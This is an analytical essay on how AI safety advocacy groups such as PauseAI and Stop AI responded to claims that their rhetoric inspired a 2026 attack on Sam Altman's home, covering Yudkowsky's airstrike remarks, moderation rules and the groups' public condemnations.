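Critics who think Yudkowsky called for violence usually cite the essay he published in TIME on 29 March 2023. He had refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted governments to ban large AI training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted them to shut down the biggest clusters of AI chips, limit the computing power anyone could use for training, and track every chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should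 "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that he wanted the world to threaten such countries with nuclear weapons. He had not written that, and in a note added on 31 March he said he meant conventional strikes, even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. Other critics claimed that he had called for "bombing datacenters", which leaves out the treaty and the governments enforcing it.

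The essay was also posted on a forum for effective altruists as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. One commenter there described the proposal more accurately but still found it alarming. The commenter said that a prominent member of the community was asking governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers, and saw this as a reason to take the rejection of naive utilitarianism seriously.

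Yudkowsky argues in his defence that all law rests on force, and that lawful force differs from private violence. In 2023 he gave the example of a city councillor who enforces planning restrictions. He thinks such restrictions are wrong but does not endorse shooting the councillor. In 2026, someone shot at a councillor's house in Indianapolis over a data centre.

In his 2026 post he explained the difference more fully, arguing that lawful force should be predictable and avoidable, and should come from a short list of known sources. People who pay their taxes know that nobody will shoot them for not paying. He wants Altman to face the same threat of state force as anyone else who builds a superintelligence, and to have "no fear of violence beyond that, nor fire in the night".

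Predictability alone doesn't distinguish the two. A gangster who demands protection money is also predictable, and his victims can avoid violence by paying. The document that police found on Moreno-Gama also contained a warning. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires that only a few known authorities may make such threats. If every frightened person could announce a rule and enforce it violently, nobody could learn all the rules, let alone obey them.

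The condition also needs some kind of accountability, because governments can be as arbitrary as gangsters, and being a state is not enough to make force legitimate. One of Yudkowsky's readers made this point with the English Civil War, in which Parliament justified fighting Charles I by accusing him of breaking the country's own rules. People can often challenge a government's decisions in court, in the press or at an election, but they have no way to appeal an individual's decision to throw a petrol bomb.

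The word "lawful" fits part of the proposal badly. Countries that sign a treaty agree to its enforcement, but Yudkowsky also wanted to strike countries that had not signed, which he admitted would be extraordinary. Such a strike could be illegal even if it were predictable and avoidable. His precedent was Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, which the United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned as a violation of the UN Charter.

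State enforcement of a worldwide ban avoids most of the objections to a private attack. It could lower the risk because it would apply everywhere. Governments could try diplomacy first, and many people would have to agree on the danger before anyone used force. None of this is true of an attack on an executive's house, so a person can consistently support the ban and condemn the attack.

In a 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, the engineer John Alioto called the line about airstrikes violent rhetoric that had helped create the conditions for the attack on Altman's home. Shapira replied that the line only described how countries would have to enforce any strict treaty. Shapira is right about what the line means, but Alioto's claim is about its effects. To support it, Alioto would need evidence that the attacker had read the line and taken it as encouragement.

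Even with this distinction, the strikes may be unwise. In 2026 Yudkowsky imagined North Korea, with about 50 nuclear bombs, building a secret data centre out of stolen chips. He thinks the United States and China should destroy it if diplomacy fails, and he doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that doing so would lead to their own destruction. If he is wrong about those leaders, millions of people could die to prevent a disaster that many experts think unlikely.

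## How have AI safety groups kept their distance, and has it worked?

AI safety groups forbid violence, expel people who threaten it and condemn attacks. Many of their members insist that they like technology, although the groups now campaign alongside people who don't. Nobody seems to have studied whether any of this prevents violence. Opponents have still blamed the groups for the attack on Sam Altman's home, but there is little sign that voters have turned against the cause.

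### Rules for protesters

Anyone who joins a PauseAI protest makes the eight promises in the group's *Protesters Code of Conduct*. Protesters agree not to be violent or provoke others, to obey the law, and to report threatening behaviour to the organisers or the police. The last promise, headed "Action over doom", commits them to talking about solutions, which PauseAI hopes will make people feel less powerless.

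After the threats against OpenAI in November 2025, PauseAI US described its rules in a statement. An Effective Altruism Forum post reproduced the statement along with WIRED's report. Volunteers sign an agreement to be non-violent and obey the law. Organisers check signs and reject some because a word or picture, such as blood, might suggest violence. They also forbid figurative threats. One volunteer keeps the pavement clear.

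These checks apply to people who volunteer or attend protests. PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform, is deliberately open to anyone. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* forbids threats there and lists penalties ranging from a private talk to a permanent ban and a report to the authorities. But a stranger can post on the server for years without meeting another member.

### What the groups knew about the suspect

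Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of the attack, was such a stranger. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he posted 34 messages in about two years, attended no events and had no role in the group. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they thought was ambiguous. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator then began deleting his messages, as the group usually does with banned users, but stopped when colleagues realised investigators might need them. PauseAI was wise to admit this, because anyone who noticed the missing messages might have suspected a cover-up.

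Goldman quotes a message from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." It is unclear whether this message prompted the warning. A moderator could infer little from it, since someone about to phone a senator could write the same words. PauseAI's *Values*, a page for members, also says "We need to act."

Months before his arrest, he allegedly suggested "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs" in other online chats, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by RealClearMarkets. He was referring to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering a health insurance executive. If PauseAI's description of the 34 messages is right, its moderators never saw that suggestion.

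Stop AI had a clearer warning. It says he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting several months before the attack. Stop AI fairly cited this as proof that it enforces its rules. But the rule also drove him away from people who might have argued with him, when a moderator could have asked why he wanted to know.

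Expecting volunteers to report every such question to the police would be unreasonable. Most people who ask are probably joking, curious or trying to cause trouble, and a group that reported them all would be treating speech as a sign of terrorism, as the Philadelphia police analysts did. Stop AI could do far more about Sam Kirchner because its members knew him.

Even then, the group chose some of its words badly. It ended its statement about Kirchner by telling him that he hadn't yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from, followed by "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this slogan was inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people had been afraid he might hurt them, and that Kirchner's work on AI had to end for good. Another replied that Stop AI presumably meant only that he hadn't seriously hurt anyone. The message to Kirchner is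 easier to defend than the slogan, since a man who thinks he has nothing left to lose may be more dangerous.

### After the attack

The Future of Life Institute responded on the day of the attack with *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), in which its CEO, Anthony Aguirre, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" and urged the police to hold those responsible to account. PauseAI and Stop AI also condemned it. Discord separately banned the suspect for what he had allegedly done off the platform.

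On LessWrong, a forum long used to discuss AI risk, *You can't trust violence* argued that terrorism would help critics discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. Terrorism might also lead governments to treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international agreements harder. In a later post, *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, PauseAI said the attacks ran against its aims but were, "more to the point", morally wrong. PauseAI's code for protesters mentions only the damage that violence does to the cause.

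There is less evidence of practical changes. PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* requires moderators to pass concerns to a named contact, who decides whether to call the police. The protocol has no date, so it may not be a response to the attack. It deals mostly with harassment and child protection, and never mentions extremism. It lists "sudden changes in behaviour" only as a warning sign that someone is a victim. PauseAI plans to review the protocol every year and after any serious incident, so it could easily add advice on members who seem to be moving towards violence.

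Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos said within days that preventing radicalisation needed continuing work. Some proven methods exist outside the movement. Feiner notes in *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world* that the Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton advises community leaders to plan their response to political violence in advance and to train in calming people down.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that the attack might have been foreseeable, because a small technical community had raised the alarm without giving ordinary people much of a place in the movement. It noted that people inside AI safety had condemned the attack while members of the wider public celebrated it. Some groups were already trying to reach that public. Nine days after the attack, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where people who normally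 made videos about romance novels or climate change learned how to warn viewers about rogue AI. Such outreach could bring calmer people into the movement, but it also spreads the fear to many who will never meet an organiser.

### The "Luddite" label

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that they are hostile to technology in *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They support nuclear power, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), research to make people more intelligent, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They even think it was good that London burned so much coal, despite the lung cancer, because industry raised the standard of living.

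AI safety groups object to AI because of who bears the risk. People may risk their own lives, and a society may sometimes accept harm to bystanders, but a company that builds superintelligence risks the whole human species. Kaczynski, who called the Industrial Revolution a disaster and dreaded the engineering of human beings, would have hated nearly everything these groups support.

PauseAI also tries to avoid becoming a group for people who dislike technology in general. According to its *FAQ*, almost all existing AI would stay legal under its proposal. Members use AI to translate the group's website, and its leaders say they don't want "purity spirals", in which members compete to reject AI most completely.

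Opponents have called people who worry about AI risk Luddites for at least a decade. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which listed "existential risk" among the ideas of technology's enemies, along with "sustainability" and "tech ethics". The Washington Post reported that another investor, Peter Thiel, said in private lectures in San Francisco in 2025 that the Antichrist of this century would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky. This is plainly wrong about Yudkowsky, who wants scientists to make people cleverer.

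*How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, an open letter to readers, is more careful. Its author respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but complains that an "anti-AI coalition" tests messages on the public to find the ones that turn people against AI. Campaigners of every kind test their messages, so the complaint is persuasive only if the coalition chooses messages its members don't believe.

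PauseAI has had little success getting rid of the milder label "anti-AI". After its members complained in November 2025, Transformer amended its guide to the protest groups to clarify that not all of them oppose every form of AI. In April 2026, Transformer's article about the attack called PauseAI an "anti-AI activist group", and so did Fortune's headline. "Anti-AI" is much shorter than an accurate description, so journalists will probably keep using it.

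"Luddite" fits better than Thiel intended, since the original Luddites worked with machines and objected to how employers used particular ones. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) uses the term as a compliment for people who don't want companies alone to decide how AI is used. But the Luddites were also violent, so groups being asked about a firebombing have good reason to avoid the name.

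### Unusual allies

A group that calls itself techno-optimist may still need the support of people who are not. The signatories of the October 2025 superintelligence statement included Steve Bannon; Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

In March 2026, a similar mixture of organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). They include the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, but also Progressive Democrats of America, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI endorsed it too. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bannon, Bernie Sanders and Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, were due to appear at the same event in Washington in September 2026.

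PauseAI asks its members only to agree on a pause, arguing that people can want one for different reasons, such as fear of extinction or worry about cyberattacks or democracy. It also forbids partisan politics, because it doesn't want AI safety to become a cause of the left or the right. That rule makes it equally hard to turn away Bannon's or Sanders's supporters. A treaty would have to survive changes of government, so support from one party would not be enough.

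The disadvantage is that the allies may agree on nothing else. Many religious conservatives would be appalled by the research into human enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares support. A union that wants to save its members' jobs would have no reason to stop campaigning if engineers proved that AI was safe. And anyone who thinks Bannon's politics are reactionary may reasonably ask why a movement that tries so hard to avoid extremists would share a platform with him. Organisers aren't to blame for sharing a belief with someone, but they do choose their speakers, and an invitation makes a speaker more respectable.

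The left has its own version of this dispute. Many socialists dismiss warnings about powerful AI as hype that helps the industry. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) urges them to take the danger seriously and combine union power with state regulation. It also asks them to stop treating whistleblowers as "tech bros" and blue-collar workers as class traitors. Construction workers, for example, may want the data centres their neighbours are fighting.

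Opposition to data centres also divides potential allies. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) sorts American AI politics into six groups, including an "AI safety" faction and "AI populists", who care most about who holds power. In an earlier version of the guide, Gage wrote that populists mostly see a moratorium on data centres as a way to win time for wider rules, but that some think AI regulation should not be tied to that fight. Safety groups face a similar choice. They can gain many supporters by joining a campaign about water and electricity bills, but those supporters may stop campaigning once the company builds elsewhere.

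Some coalitions that want to restrain AI also want to build it, which an anti-technology radical would oppose. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which Aguirre helped to found, has more than 50 member organisations and plans to design its own "safe, open, and fair" AI systems.

### Are the condemnations just words?

The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan thought it wasn't enough for "doomers" to say "we condemn this". He called the attack "the logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Critics had made a similar complaint about Stop AI months earlier. City Journal pointed out that the group professed non-violence while filling its protests with talk of death and murder, and quoted Kirchner's demand that OpenAI's executives be "charged with attempted murder of eight billion people". Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* blamed the wider movement's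 language too.

The complaint about Stop AI is fair, because a group's ban on violence means less when its leaders describe their opponents as mass killers. Stop AI's protesters have also used this language against people who work on AI safety. In February 2025, one of them climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called a speaker a murderer. The speaker chaired a trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

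Krishnan's demand is harder to meet, because people who believe that AI will probably kill everyone can't remove the alarming part of their message without hiding what they believe. PauseAI says it doesn't "sugarcoat" its warnings. Mowshowitz complains that critics set impossible standards, attacking people for not condemning violence loudly enough when they had condemned it for years. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that Altman, who asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric", wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That exposes a double standard, but it doesn't show that the safety groups' language is harmless.

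Some groups have also gone beyond statements and lost people as a result. Elmore expelled two energetic organisers from PauseAI US, who later founded Stop AI. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired the podcaster John Sherman as its director of public engagement. According to Transformer, it quickly parted ways with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the danger. The split protected the centre's reputation but gave it no control over his later work, and he started his own organisation to warn the public about extinction.

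Another objection is that condemning an attack amounts to admitting a connection to it. This hardly applies to PauseAI, because reporters had already found the suspect's messages and silence would have looked worse. Shapira recalls that people who warn of extinction asked themselves whether they shared any blame. They did not admit blame by asking, just as a hospital does not admit negligence by investigating a death.

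A more serious problem with the pro-technology message is that safety writers who defend themselves by saying how much they love progress can seem to agree that people who don't love it are disreputable. A family living beside a data centre's gas turbines may resent being told that London's coal smoke was worth it. Altman was more tactful, writing after the attack that he sympathised with anti-technology sentiments and that technology "isn't always good for everyone". Safety groups could avoid the problem by distancing themselves only from violence. Yudkowsky, for example, can truthfully say that he disagrees with Anti-Tech Revolution about industry, while accepting that its members have as much right to campaign lawfully as he does.

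### Al Gore and the billboard

Environmentalists had to deal with comparisons to Kaczynski long before AI campaigners did. After Tony Snow compared the manifesto with Al Gore's book *Earth in the Balance* in 1995, an online quiz asked readers to guess whether Gore or Kaczynski had written various gloomy passages about civilisation. The quiz was hard because both men complained about some of the same things. It left out their remedies, including Gore's proposal that governments fund cleaner technology around the world.

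In May 2012 the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, put Kaczynski's police photograph on a billboard beside a Chicago expressway. The caption read, "I still believe in Global Warming. Do you?" Heartland planned to use Fidel Castro and the murderer Charles Manson next. It took the billboard down after about a day, but several corporate donors withdrew their support, and staff in its insurance programme left to found their own think tank. The billboard did more obvious damage to Heartland than to climate scientists, who didn't need to change their forecasts.

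Safety groups can't count on the same luck. Kaczynski had no connection with Gore and did not kill over global warming, whereas the man accused of attacking Altman's home had joined both protest groups' forums and apparently wrote about extinction from AI. The older comparison also did some harm. If Fleming is right about where the "ecoterrorist" label came from, researchers were still counting Kaczynski's murders as environmentalist violence decades after that argument.

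### Has it changed opinion or prevented attacks?

The statements reached the public. Three days after the attack, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WYSU, quoted Aguirre's condemnation and gave PauseAI's account of the 34 messages. Readers would have learned that the suspect had a link to the group and that the link was limited.

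Election results are the closest thing to a measure of how voters reacted. In the November 2026 midterms, by Gage's count, political committees from the AI safety and populist factions spent $44.4 million, while their industry opponents spent $27.9 million. All 11 candidates whom two populist committees tried to defeat lost. The attack evidently hadn't made it impossible to campaign against AI companies. But the committees may have targeted weak candidates, and many voters cared more about data centres than extinction, so the results can't show that the condemnations helped.

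PauseAI overstates the research when it says there is no evidence that nonviolent protests backfire. In experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, support fell when protesters blocked roads. That finding is a better argument for PauseAI's strict rules than the one it gives, because it suggests the group gains by keeping the pavement clear.

Experts on extremism haven't changed their categories much either. Abrams, writing for GNET, calls Kaczynski the "ideological forefather" of modern anti-technology extremism, and includes in that category people who want to destroy only AI. She is classifying violent extremists, so she isn't accusing PauseAI of anything. But a man who attacks an AI company out of fear of extinction will still appear in the same literature as Kaczynski, even though Yudkowsky supports other technologies such as nuclear power.

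It is even harder to tell whether the rules prevent violence. One group had warned the man accused of attacking Altman's home, and another had given him a firm answer, but neither stopped him if the charges are true. People who were talked out of violence don't appear in police records. PauseAI's argument that peaceful outlets keep desperate people from acting alone is plausible but untested. Some desperate people risk only their own lives. Pho reported that Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 2 December 2026.

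A single year without a serious attack would be only weak evidence that the groups' efforts had worked. Suppose there would otherwise be one such attack a year on average, and the efforts halve that. The chance of a year with no attack would rise from 37 per cent to 61 per cent. Researchers would learn more by following what happens to people whom moderators warn or ban, and whether those the moderators talk to behave differently from those they simply remove.
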